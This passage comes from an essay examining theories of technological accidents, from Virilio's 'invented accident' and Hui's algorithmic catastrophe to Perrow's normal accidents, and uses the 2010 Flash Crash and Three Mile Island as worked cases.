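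Nechvatal was right, because the hijackers were operating the aircraft and meant to kill people. Virilio himself wrote that the attackers had created a "fatal confusion" between attack and accident, but he added to that confusion by using the word "accident" loosely. His examples include earthquakes, which need no technology, and strokes of luck. Even his evidence that television is a museum of accidents was a news report of a planned demolition. The obituary *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018* describes the museum as one of several proposals he made as deliberate, ironic provocations, so it may be unfair to expect a tidy catalogue. But a museum that includes every kind of catastrophe cannot show that each technology has its own accident.

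### From possible to inevitable

Every ship can sink, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Shipwrecks require ships, but that does not mean ships must sink. Divorce requires marriage too, and many marriages last. Concorde entered passenger service in January 1976 and had no fatal crash until July 2000. If the airlines had retired it in 1999, it would have had no fatal crash on record, though it would have been just as capable of one.

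Virilio wanted more than a capacity. In 1989 he called the accident "unusual and yet inevitable". ArtsJournal's *The Accidents Waiting To Happen* summarises his view as being that only the timing and consequences are now hard to predict, because the accident itself is bound to occur. To get from "possible" to "bound to occur", he needs a premise about how often people run the risk. (The sociologist Charles Perrow reached his own claim of inevitability by another route, from the structure of complex systems.)

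Suppose a ferry has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrecked on any crossing, and the crossings are independent, so the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of a safe crossing is 0.999999. The chance that *n* crossings are all safe is 0.999999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wreck is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

| Ferries, each making four crossings a day for thirty years | Total crossings | Chance of at least one wreck |
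|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 44,000 | About 4% |
| About 23 | 1 million | About 63% |
| About 114 | 5 million | Over 99% |

The captain of one ferry can reasonably expect never to lose it, even though a wreck is close to inevitable across the fleet of 114. A company that insures the whole fleet can therefore be almost certain of paying for one.

Even for the fleet, the near-certainty of a wreck depends on the risk staying above some minimum, not just above zero. Suppose the first year's risk would produce an average of one wreck every two years, and engineers halve the risk every year after that. The expected number of wrecks over all future time is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to one. The chance of ever having a wreck would never exceed about 63%, however long the ferries ran.

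Independence matters as well. Engineers might think a new hull is equally likely to be perfectly sound or to have a flaw that sinks ferries on two crossings in a million. The average risk would still be one in a million, but the chance of a wreck in a million crossings would fall to about 43%. That chance could not rise above 50% with any number of crossings, because there is a 50% chance that the hull is sound.

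The calculation also does not measure severity. The percentages would be the same whether a "wreck" was a ferry running gently onto a sandbank or one sinking with 500 passengers.

The space shuttle shows why it matters how likely an accident is. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Over the 135 missions that shuttles eventually flew, the engineers' figure gives about a 74% chance of at least one loss, and the managers' figure about 0.1%. NASA lost two shuttles. Virilio was right to accuse NASA of underestimating the risk, but his idea that whoever invents the shuttle invents its crash could not have corrected the estimate, because it gives no probability for a crash.

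Virilio comes closest to supplying the missing premise in his 2002 foreword. He argues that the Industrial Revolution aimed to mass-produce standardised objects, so the twentieth century brought mass-produced accidents. This is an argument from exposure, and it would also explain why the accident might be becoming necessary only now. A world with tens of thousands of merchant ships cannot hope to avoid a wreck for years, the way a Bronze Age village with three boats could.

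His statistical evidence is weaker. In the 2003 essay he cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re of disasters that cost more than $35 million. In that study, man-made disasters accounted for 70% of the damage, whereas natural ones had predominated during the 1990s. One such figure cannot establish a trend, and the man-made share rises whenever there are few storms and earthquakes.

Crogan (1999), in *The Tendency the Accident and the Untimely*, finds it paradoxical that Virilio treats the accident as both unforeseeable and "substantive and non-contingent". Part of the paradox disappears in the case of ferries, because an insurer can foresee that some ferry will sink without knowing which one or when. If Virilio meant that nobody can foresee even the kind of accident, the paradox remains, and his museum of accidents loses much of its purpose because engineers could not use it to prepare for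 new kinds of accident.

Crogan thinks Virilio deliberately puts the accident before the substance to question the assumptions about time and history that optimists and critics share. On this reading, Virilio is not simply a gloomier forecaster than the people who promote new technology. The reading is sensible, since Virilio seldom estimates how likely an accident is, and it means that a planner should not treat "inevitable" as an estimate of risk.

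### Learning from accidents

Featherstone's *Speed and Violence* quotes an interview in which Virilio says that technologies develop only when people analyse and overcome their accidents. His example is the railway block system, which divides a line into sections and normally allows only one train into each. He says that engineers invented it in 1880 in response to collisions, and that the SOS signal followed the sinking of the Titanic.

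His history is unreliable. British railways were using the block system well before 1880, and an international conference adopted SOS in 1906, six years before the Titanic sank. But other cases support the general point. In June 1889, carriages from an excursion train ran backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind, killing 80 people. Within months, Parliament let the government require railways to use the block system on passenger lines.

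Featherstone concludes that if each crash helps engineers rebuild the technology, crashes keep technological progress going, and it becomes doubtful whether they are accidental at all. He suggests that a single crash looks like an accident, but over a long period crashes look like a regular part of the process.

If we define accidents by intention, Featherstone's doubt disappears. Nobody let the carriages roll down the hill at Armagh so that Parliament would change the law, and a useful result does not make an event deliberate. His moral point is stronger. People who describe disasters as lessons can easily start to treat the deaths as necessary for progress, and Featherstone values the museum of accidents because it would commemorate the victims. Learning from accidents also weakens the case that they are inevitable, since every effective remedy lowers the risk on later trips.

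### Whether the claim is trivial

If Virilio means only that a technology can fail in ways that were impossible before it existed, his claim is hard to dispute but seems too obvious to need a museum. Nechvatal thought visitors learned little more from the exhibition than that "shit happens".

The claim can also be true only because of how we describe an accident. There were no car crashes before cars, but carriages had long been colliding and killing people. Whether the car brought a new kind of accident or more of an old one depends on whether we call the event a car crash or a road collision. Even if a technology does bring its own kind of accident, it may not make life more dangerous. Electric lighting brought electrocution into the home, but it also replaced gas lamps and candles, which started fires.

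The idea that every technology brings its own accident is best read as a demand that people study how a technology might fail before they release it. Virilio wrote in *Open Sky* (1997) that we need to examine the hidden face of new technologies before it "reveals itself in spite of us". Zachary Loeb develops this reading in *Inventing the Shipwreck*, published in Real Life. He denies that Virilio thought every plane would crash, and says that recognising a possible accident does not mean treating it as inevitable. People have to admit that a crash could happen before they can try to prevent it.

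Read this way, the claim has some content, since a company can fail to meet the demand. It also does not need the missing step, because the possibility of a serious accident is enough reason to look for it. But the idea is less original than Virilio's language suggests. In the late 1940s, the American military was already using a formal method to list the ways equipment could fail and the effects of each failure. Virilio mentions car companies that carry out more than 400 crash tests a year. His contribution is to argue that the public, and not only engineers, should see the results.

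The demand is easier to meet for some technologies than for others. It is easy to guess what might happen to a ship, but Loeb admits that computers and the internet have no single equivalent of the plane crash. He mentions the six-hour Facebook outage of October 2021, which was a joke to some users but cut others off from a service they relied on. His other candidates range from hacking to environmental damage. To decide which to investigate first, a developer needs to know how likely each failure is, how many people it would affect and how badly.

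Critics disagree about whether Virilio's exaggeration helps. Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, admires him as a critic of war but finds his view of technology one-sided, because it leaves out how computers and new media can make people freer. Hill replies that Virilio called himself a critic of the art of technology, and that he overstated the worst possibilities so that people would reject them. Exaggeration may well persuade a complacent company to look for faults, but it is less useful when every option carries a risk of accident, as when an island council has to choose between buying a ferry and letting patients reach the mainland hospital in small private boats.

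## From single accidents to an accidental technological system

When a ferry sinks, ferries elsewhere can usually keep running, and people far away learn of the wreck hours later, if at all. Virilio thought electronic networks had changed this. In his later books he wrote less about the specific accident and more about the integral accident, which spreads through connected systems so that people everywhere feel it at once.

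The integral accident is one of several senses in which writers call technology as a whole accidental. Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, argues that automation built to remove chance produces a new kind of chance. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler held that technology has no prior essence or plan and began from something humans lacked. A 2023 volume of essays opens with the suggestion that accidents also produce technologies, and that some so-called accidents are only technology working in ways nobody wants. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, because "accident" means something different in each.

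### Virilio on the accident felt everywhere

Distance used to protect people from most accidents. A derailment blocked one line, and the railway could warn the next train. Virilio argues that instant communication removes this protection. In *The Threat of the First Global Civil War* (Virilio and de Kerckhove, 2004), he says that "we live in global time and no longer in local time". If banks, airports and newsrooms on several continents act on the same signals at the same moment, a false signal can reach all of them before anyone corrects it.

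Virilio calls the connected system accidental, rather than any device in it. Even if every computer in a network works properly, the network could still spread a mistake efficiently.

Virilio was predicting the general accident. In his 1995 article *Speed and Information: Cyberspace Alarm!*, he wrote that nobody had yet seen it and that a stock market collapse was only a slight foretaste of it. This makes his claim hard to test. If he meant only that such an accident is possible, a critic would have to show that something always stops a failure from spreading. If he meant that it will happen, a long record of failures that stayed within one country or industry would count against him, but since he gave no date, he could always reply that the record was too short.

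In *Virilio and Total Thought*, Cubitt finds a more ambitious version in Virilio's late books, which treat the train wreck, the atom bomb, and what Virilio called the information bomb and the genetic bomb as parts of a single catastrophe. This could mean that one disaster helps to cause another, which a historian can check case by case, or that all of them belong to the same story about progress, which no evidence could disprove.

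Cubitt sympathises with the attempt to think about ecology, economics and the media together, but he believes Virilio overstated how complete the system is. Data analysts seem to have no interest in most of the world's people, and technical glitches and economic errors keep weakening the power Virilio attributed to the media. This complicates the idea of the integral accident, because an accident can be felt everywhere only if the connections work everywhere, and poorly connected places have some protection.

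### Hui on automation and chance

Hui's *Algorithmic Catastrophe* (2015) starts from Virilio but develops a different argument. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates suggests that an art of measurement could save people from depending on luck. On Hui's account, people have kept building their reasoning into tools and institutions to overcome chance, and the result is a "second nature", part natural and part technical, which produces chance events of its own. His example is Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 knocked out the power that cooled a Japanese nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami was natural, but it could cause a meltdown only because people had built a nuclear plant on the coast.

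He then borrows Aristotle's two words for chance and argues that the *automaton*, in its modern form, automation, is creating a new form of *tuche*, the kind of chance that Aristotle reserved for agents who can deliberate. A trading program does not deliberate, but it does a job that people used to do by deliberating. When two such programs interact in a market with results that neither owner wanted, the event looks more like two shoppers meeting by chance than like a stone landing on someone's head.

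For Hui, then, the outcome of automated reasoning is accidental, even when the reasoning follows its rules correctly. He also cites a design principle of Amazon's cloud computing service, "everything fails", but this is weaker evidence. Engineers who expect every disk to fail keep copies on other disks, so most failures become routine and customers never hear of them. The example shows that chance survives automation, but it hardly shows a catastrophe.

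It would count against Hui if the harm had a familiar cause, such as a typing mistake, or if people produced the same pattern without automation. On 28 May 1962, when people still traded shares by hand, the Dow Jones Industrial Average (an index of 30 large American companies) fell 5.7%, and by the 31st it had regained the loss. Sudden collapses followed by rebounds therefore predate automated trading. Hui could answer that the brokers of 1962 had overnight to reconsider, whereas nobody can reconsider within a few milliseconds. This difference is real, but it may be one of speed rather than a new kind of chance.

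Díaz Alva (2023) raises a different objection in *Technics and Contingency*. He distinguishes three meanings of contingency in computing: unstable operation, unpredictable results, and the production of something new. He thinks that looking for contingency in glitches and crashes risks treating it as something that enters computers from outside, so he would rather study computers when they are working as intended.

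The objection fits some financial disasters better than others. Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, mentions Knight Capital, an American firm that lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 because of an error in its trading algorithm. That was a malfunction, but if programs that work correctly can also crash a market, Hui has an example that meets Díaz Alva's own standard. The example would show only that the result was unpredictable, not that computers had created something new in his sense.

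In a later interview with Lovink, *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Hui contrasts machines that work by a linear chain of causes with recursive systems, which keep feeding their results back into themselves. An unexpected event may wreck a linear machine, but a recursive system, such as a living organism or a machine learning program, can use the event to develop. However, feedback can also magnify a disturbance, as it does when a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, so knowing that a system is recursive is not enough to predict whether an unexpected event will help or harm it.

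### Stiegler on the origin of technics

Stiegler (1952–2020) was interested in how technology began rather than how it fails. In the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), he retells a myth that also comes from the *Protagoras*. The Titan Epimetheus gives each animal a useful quality, such as fur, claws or speed, then finds he has nothing left for humans. To make up for the mistake, his brother Prometheus steals fire and skill in the crafts from the gods.

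Stiegler took this to mean that humans have no prior essence for their tools to serve. They begin with a lack, which technics fills. By technics he meant tools, skills and ways of keeping memories outside the body, such as writing. If human nature did not determine in advance what technics should be, the history of technics does not follow a plan.

In Stiegler's account, humans and their technology are accidental in Aristotle's sense: it is not essential that they are as they are. Technics would still have begun in the way Stiegler described if no machine had ever hurt anyone. An unplanned beginning does not make technology dangerous, any more than it makes language dangerous. A writer who moves from Stiegler's accident to Virilio's is changing the subject, even though both philosophers can cite Aristotle.

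A myth cannot establish how humans evolved, but Stiegler also relied on the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who argued that the human body and its tools developed together. Evidence that our ancestors were fully human before they made tools would count against his argument, but archaeologists have, if anything, found the opposite. The oldest stone tools yet discovered, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, older than any known fossil of our genus.

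It is more doubtful that humans were poorly equipped before they had tools. Chimpanzees are not poorly equipped, yet they crack nuts with stones. Humans have small teeth and weak jaws, but these may be a result of cutting and cooking food rather than the reason people started. Stiegler could accept that, since he thought that humans and tools made each other, but he could not then treat the lack as a condition that existed before any tools. His claim about planning applies only to the history of all such tools taken together, which nobody planned, since someone who chips a stone usually knows what kind of edge she wants.

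### Accidents that produce technologies

Brouwer and van Tuinen (2023) quote Virilio's idea that each period of technology brings its own accidents, and then suggest that the reverse could also be true, with accidents giving rise to technologies. Some of these accidents are lucky mistakes. Charles Goodyear is said to have discovered how to make rubber durable when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. Others are disasters that give people a reason to act, as the runaway carriages at Armagh did for railway signalling. In such cases only the occasion for the technology is accidental, because people develop the remedy deliberately.

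The claim that accidents drive technology fails for any technology that people already had before the accident, as in Virilio's story about the SOS signal. The claim is certainly true of some technologies, but showing that it holds in general would also require counting the many inventions that had no accident behind them.

The editors also raise the possibility that the supposed accidents of machine learning are cases of a system working in ways we do not want. The results would then be accidental only in relation to our wishes. This description would not fit a system that failed to meet a standard people had agreed on beforehand. The editors ask what forms of power and authority accidents create. One answer is that whoever investigates a failure gains some power to decide what counted as normal.

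### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to Borch, the Dow was at one point down 998.5 points, or more than 9%, equivalent to about a trillion dollars. Most of the fall happened in four and a half minutes.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Much of it concerns the E-mini, a contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. Some of the busiest traders that day were high-frequency trading firms, which use programs to buy and sell within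 fractions of a second and try not to hold much of anything for long.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | With investors already worried about European debt, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | High-frequency traders, who have bought some of these contracts, begin to sell as well, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
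| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than they started with |
| 2:45:28 pm | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then rises |
| 2:45 to 3:00 pm | Many individual shares still trade at absurd prices |
| About 3:00 pm | Most shares have largely recovered |

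The fund's program had an instruction to keep its sales at 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. This would be reasonable if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers, but high-frequency traders were rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves, which the report compared to a game of hot potato. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next is 900. If they pass contracts around faster and the count rises to 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, although nobody new has arrived who wants to keep them. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the fund had once taken more than five hours over one of similar size.

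By 2:45, buy orders for E-minis were worth less than 1% of what they had been that morning. Many firms that normally traded shares also withdrew, some because their systems had paused when prices moved too far. Some orders then met only placeholder quotes, which firms post at prices they never expect to trade at, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The main indices ended the day down only about 3%, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

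The suggestion about unwanted functioning fits the programs well. The fund's program ran as instructed. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), who studied records of individual E-mini trades, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. But the market as a whole malfunctioned, because a market that prices a sound company at a penny a share fails to do what people want it for. The exchanges decided only after the crash exactly where the malfunction began, when they cancelled trades as "clearly erroneous" if the price was more than 60% away from its earlier level. Someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price was stuck with the sale.

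The crash is also a good example for Hui, because the loop between the fund's program and the traders' programs led to a result that nobody had chosen. But an ordinary human decision contributed too, since someone at the fund had left out a price limit. As for whether accidents produce technologies, the crash did not produce the five-second safeguard, which already existed, but in June 2010 regulators approved a new rule that paused trading in a single share after a sudden large move. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that further recommendations followed in February 2011. The crash has no bearing on Stiegler's claim, which is about how humans and tools began.

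According to the official account of the crash, the harm came largely from programs that worked as intended, so one group of linked markets comes close to being accidental as a whole. The crash does not show that this is true of technology in general, because many technologies are not linked to one another.

### The dispute over Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow. American authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. Large sell orders make other traders expect the price to fall, so they lower their own prices, and the spoofer can profit from the movement. The official 2010 report on the crash had not mentioned Sarao, but prosecutors now said he had helped cause it.

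Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The original charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had helped the government identify other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the 2010 crash.

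That caution was wise, because his plea establishes only that he spoofed, not that he brought down the market. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the trading millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they attributed it, as the regulators did, to the state of the market that day combined with a large sell order carried out in a particularly disruptive way. The timing also counts in Sarao's favour. He admitted to deceptive trading from at least January 2009 until at least April 2014, but there was only one Flash Crash in that period. By the government's own account, he cancelled his largest set of fake orders at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

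None of this proves that he had no effect. His orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, so that fewer remained when the fund's program was selling. If so, he contributed to what happened even if someone else triggered it.

The fund's role is also disputed. Fortune (2016) notes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested the regulators' conclusion, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several people in the industry did not believe the fund's sale was the cause. The fund's 75,000 contracts made up only about 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day. However, a day's total is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb in twenty minutes when buyers are leaving.

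Aldrich and colleagues remarked that if trading on Sarao's scale could have such large effects, modern share markets would be alarmingly fragile, and they gave this as a reason to doubt the government's case. Virilio would probably have thought the markets were that fragile.

Even if Sarao contributed to the crash, it can still count as an accident. He meant to deceive other traders and move prices to his advantage, but there is no sign that he intended a collapse. He is like the robber who hits a pedestrian while driving away.

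### Matthewman's objection

In *Accidentology* (2013), the sociologist Steve Matthewman treats the Flash Crash as a possible early sign of the integral accident and uses it to judge Virilio's whole theory of accidents. He credits Virilio with drawing attention to the accidents that threaten highly connected societies. But he finds that Virilio prefers suggestion to evidence, and so produces grand theories about general conditions that do not exist. He also thinks that Virilio, by focusing on the politics of speed, leaves out the politics of wealth and how accidents and crises belong to the economic system.

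The first complaint is hard to answer. Virilio's claim about global time, for example, does not distinguish a trader in Chicago from a farmer who has never owned a share.

The second is persuasive but incomplete. Firms in these markets buy speed. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey, reportedly at a cost of about $300 million, to save traders a few milliseconds. Borch retells the journalist Michael Lewis's story of Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada who kept getting slightly worse prices than the ones on his screen. Katsuyama worked out that faster firms were detecting his orders and trading ahead of them. After the Flash Crash, investors who had shown little interest in his warnings began to call him. To understand why the market worked at such speeds, we have to know who was making money from it.

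But wealth does not explain everything about that afternoon either. People also made money from share trading in 1962, yet that collapse and recovery took days. The profit motive helps explain why firms built fast systems, and the speed of those systems helps explain why the fall was over before most investors knew it had started. Matthewman is right that Virilio left out half of the explanation, but the account needs speed as well as wealth.

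### Does a five-second pause refute the integral accident?

The Flash Crash looks like a poor example of Virilio's integral accident if such an accident spreads everywhere before anyone can respond. A rule that the exchange had written in advance stopped the fall in the E-mini with a pause in trading of only five seconds. Borch considers the real economic effects rather limited and much less serious than those of the October 1987 crash, when the Dow lost 22.6% in a day and took nearly two years to recover. He suggests that the Flash Crash attracts so much attention partly because it fits old fears about runaway machines and stampeding crowds.

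The Flash Crash was also not felt everywhere at once. The news channel CNBC published an article at 2:58, and a Wall Street Journal writer was using the name "Flash Crash" by 4:15, so most people first heard of the event when it was practically over. Many would not have noticed it without the news. Financial losses are also unusually easy to reverse compared with the damage from a shipwreck, because an exchange can cancel trades.

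The best reply on Virilio's behalf is that he described market crashes as only a slight foretaste, and a small, brief event can still show how a larger one might spread. His defenders can also point to why the pause worked. One exchange controlled trading in the E-mini, so one safeguard could stop all of it. Individual shares traded on many exchanges with different rules, and there the disorder lasted for another quarter of an hour. The world's networks as a whole also lack a single safeguard that could stop them.

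Pauses can also do harm, in what Virilio could have called the specific accidents of the circuit breaker. On 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening, the newer safeguards halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts made it difficult for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets twice in four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities suspended it.

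A pause also doesn't help when the damage comes before it. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations in several countries that same day. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. The outage is closer to what Virilio had in mind than the Flash Crash, because it reached several continents before anyone could stop it.

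The reply supports the claim that connected systems can spread harm faster than people can respond, but not the stronger claim that an accident affecting everyone will happen. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike failure affected less than 1% of Windows computers, and offices that used different security software could keep working. How far a failure spreads depends on how many organisations rely on the same product, who can stop the failure, and whether there is enough slack to give them time to act. These factors differ between systems, so an airline assessing its own risk would learn more from a list of its suppliers than from a theory of global time.

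## Accidents caused by interactions inside a complex system

The American sociologist Charles Perrow asked why a small failure stays small in some systems and destroys others. He began with the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, writing a paper on its organisational aspects for the official inquiry and then an article, *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to aircraft, dams and chemical plants. Like Virilio, he held that some accidents are inevitable, but his reason applies only to systems whose parts are connected in particular ways.

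### Component failure accidents and system accidents

In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. Faults can occur in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings. Engineers expect this and add alarms, buffers and backups, which deal with most failures.

In a system accident, several failures, perhaps all of them small, interact in a way nobody anticipated. The safeguards may not help, because their designers had a different emergency in mind, and the operators may not understand what they are seeing. In a component failure accident, by contrast, one or more failures follow a sequence that the designers could anticipate. For example, anyone with a diagram of the plant can see that if a pump seizes, the boiler it feeds may run dry.

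Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they are always possible in certain systems, not because they happen often. Ohio University's *Book Review* quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." This is a little too strong, since everyone dies but a plant may close before it has its accident. According to RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note on aviation safety, Perrow's wording also leaves out a step. Complexity is a standing condition that does not produce an accident until some event triggers it. Whether an accident is close to inevitable therefore depends on how often small failures occur and how long people run the system, as it did for the ferries.

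### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorts systems by how their parts interact and by how much slack they have. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways. It tends to be high where parts are close together or share a connection, where feedback loops are common, and where operators must infer what is happening from indirect measurements. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can disrupt the earlier one. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

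A tightly coupled system has no slack. Its steps cannot be delayed, they have to happen in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. The only spare parts or substitutes are those the designers provided, whereas people can improvise in a loosely coupled system.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

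Perrow expected system accidents mainly in systems like nuclear plants, where failures are hard to understand and operators have too little time to work them out. Dams, universities and assembly lines lack at least one of these features. When part of a dam gives way, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, some of them valued, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision the next term. A supervisor can stop an assembly line while a mechanic repairs it.

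Engineers can sometimes change a system's position in the table. The jet engine has simpler interactions than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic controllers loosened the coupling of their system when they could keep aircraft further apart and in separate lanes. Perrow thought nearly all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become less so. He worried about the ones that had not and that could kill hundreds of people at once. He argued that societies should redesign these systems, shrink them or give them up. For example, he suggested that storage pools for spent nuclear fuel should no longer be put on top of power plants, where a loss of power could be disastrous. Ten years later, the pool above reactor 4 at Fukushima became one of the main worries of the emergency, although it did not run dry.

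### Local discretion and central control

Perrow's table also bears on who should make decisions. When interactions are complex, the people nearest the equipment are the most likely to make sense of an odd combination of small failures, so they need freedom to depart from instructions. Perrow thought tightly coupled systems needed central control, because there is no time for discussion and only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. A university can leave decisions to its departments and a dam can manage with central control, but a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs local freedom and central control at the same time.

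Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to provide both. He found that the managers of risky systems usually favoured central control, which suited them anyway, and he saw no clear solution except a large redesign that would make the system less efficient.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply, called feedwater, to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with steam at the top and water below, kept the pressure steady. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer.

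Shortly before 4 am on 28 March 1979, workers were using air and water to clear a blocked pipe in the feedwater system. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that controlled some of the system's valves. The valves closed, and the feedwater pumps stopped.

| Time since the pumps stopped | What happened in the plant | What the operators could see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 seconds | Pressure rises, a relief valve on the pressurizer opens, and the reactor shuts itself down | Alarms that fit an ordinary shutdown |
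| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open, and water starts to escape | A light showing that the power that opened the valve is off, so they assume it has closed |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block both of their lines | The pumps running. One of the two warning lights is under a maintenance tag, and nobody notices the other |
| 2 minutes | Two high-pressure pumps start adding about 1,000 gallons a minute to the reactor system | Low pressure, but a high and rising level in the pressurizer |
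| About 4½ minutes | An operator stops one high-pressure pump and cuts back the other | A level suggesting that there is too much water |
| 5½ minutes | Water starts to boil in the reactor, and the steam pushes more water into the pressurizer | The level rising further, with no direct sign of boiling |
| 8 minutes | Emergency feedwater reaches the steam generators | Someone has noticed the closed valves, and an operator opens them |
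| 10 to 40 minutes | Escaped water fills a drain tank and spills onto the floor | A hot drain pipe and a high-water alarm |
| 1 hour to 1 hour 40 minutes | The main coolant pumps shake because they are pumping steam as well as water | Pumps that seem about to break, so they turn all four off |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Someone closes a backup valve, and the leak stops | Pressure beginning to rise |

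Each of these signs had an innocent explanation. The drain pipe was usually hot because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. About half an hour into the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, sensors showed that the water leaving the core was hotter than they could measure, and the staff concluded that the sensors had failed. A stuck valve would have explained nearly everything, but the operators had ruled that out within the first 15 seconds.

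The most misleading combination was low pressure with a high water level. The plant's technical support superintendent, who arrived at about 4:45, later said he had never seen the two together. The operators had also learned in training to fear filling the whole system with water, which would make the pressure hard to control. They had no comparable training in what a slow leak might look like, so they worried about overfilling the system while the core was running short of water.

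The operators also had more than 100 alarms going off. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave them no useful information. By the time the leak stopped, the upper part of the core was out of the water. More than half of the core eventually melted, but the building around it stayed intact.

Perrow counts four failures, which seem to be the fault that stopped the pumps, the closed valves on the emergency lines, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and he thought the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. The closed valves cut off emergency feedwater for eight minutes, which had no significant physical effect on the outcome, but they gave the operators another problem to solve while the leak continued. An engineer who traced only the flow of water and heat would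 miss this effect.

The accident also shows both sides of Perrow's dilemma about control. A strict central rule to leave the high-pressure pumps running would have saved the core. But the leak stopped only when somebody thought to close the backup valve, which Perrow credits to the insight of a person who had just arrived. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and one operator testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

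### Whether anyone could have anticipated it

Other investigations of the Three Mile Island accident had concluded that its fundamental cause was operator error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not regard this as an explanation. It also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room.

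The Commission also found evidence that makes Three Mile Island a less convincing example of a system accident. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, studied a similar case in which operators had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that doing so in other circumstances could lead to a very serious accident and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

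So at least one person had foreseen the most important part of the sequence, and this was enough to have prevented the accident. Perrow could reply that nobody had foreseen all four failures together. But by that standard, almost any accident is a system accident if we describe it in enough detail. It seems better to ask whether someone foresaw enough of the accident to prevent it.

*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) contrasts Perrow's technological explanation with one based on failures of management. The unheeded warning supports Hopkins's explanation. The Commission called an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable" because of faults that the company, its suppliers and the regulator could have corrected, whereas Perrow meant that an accident was bound to happen eventually even if everyone did their job well.

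### Why backups disappoint

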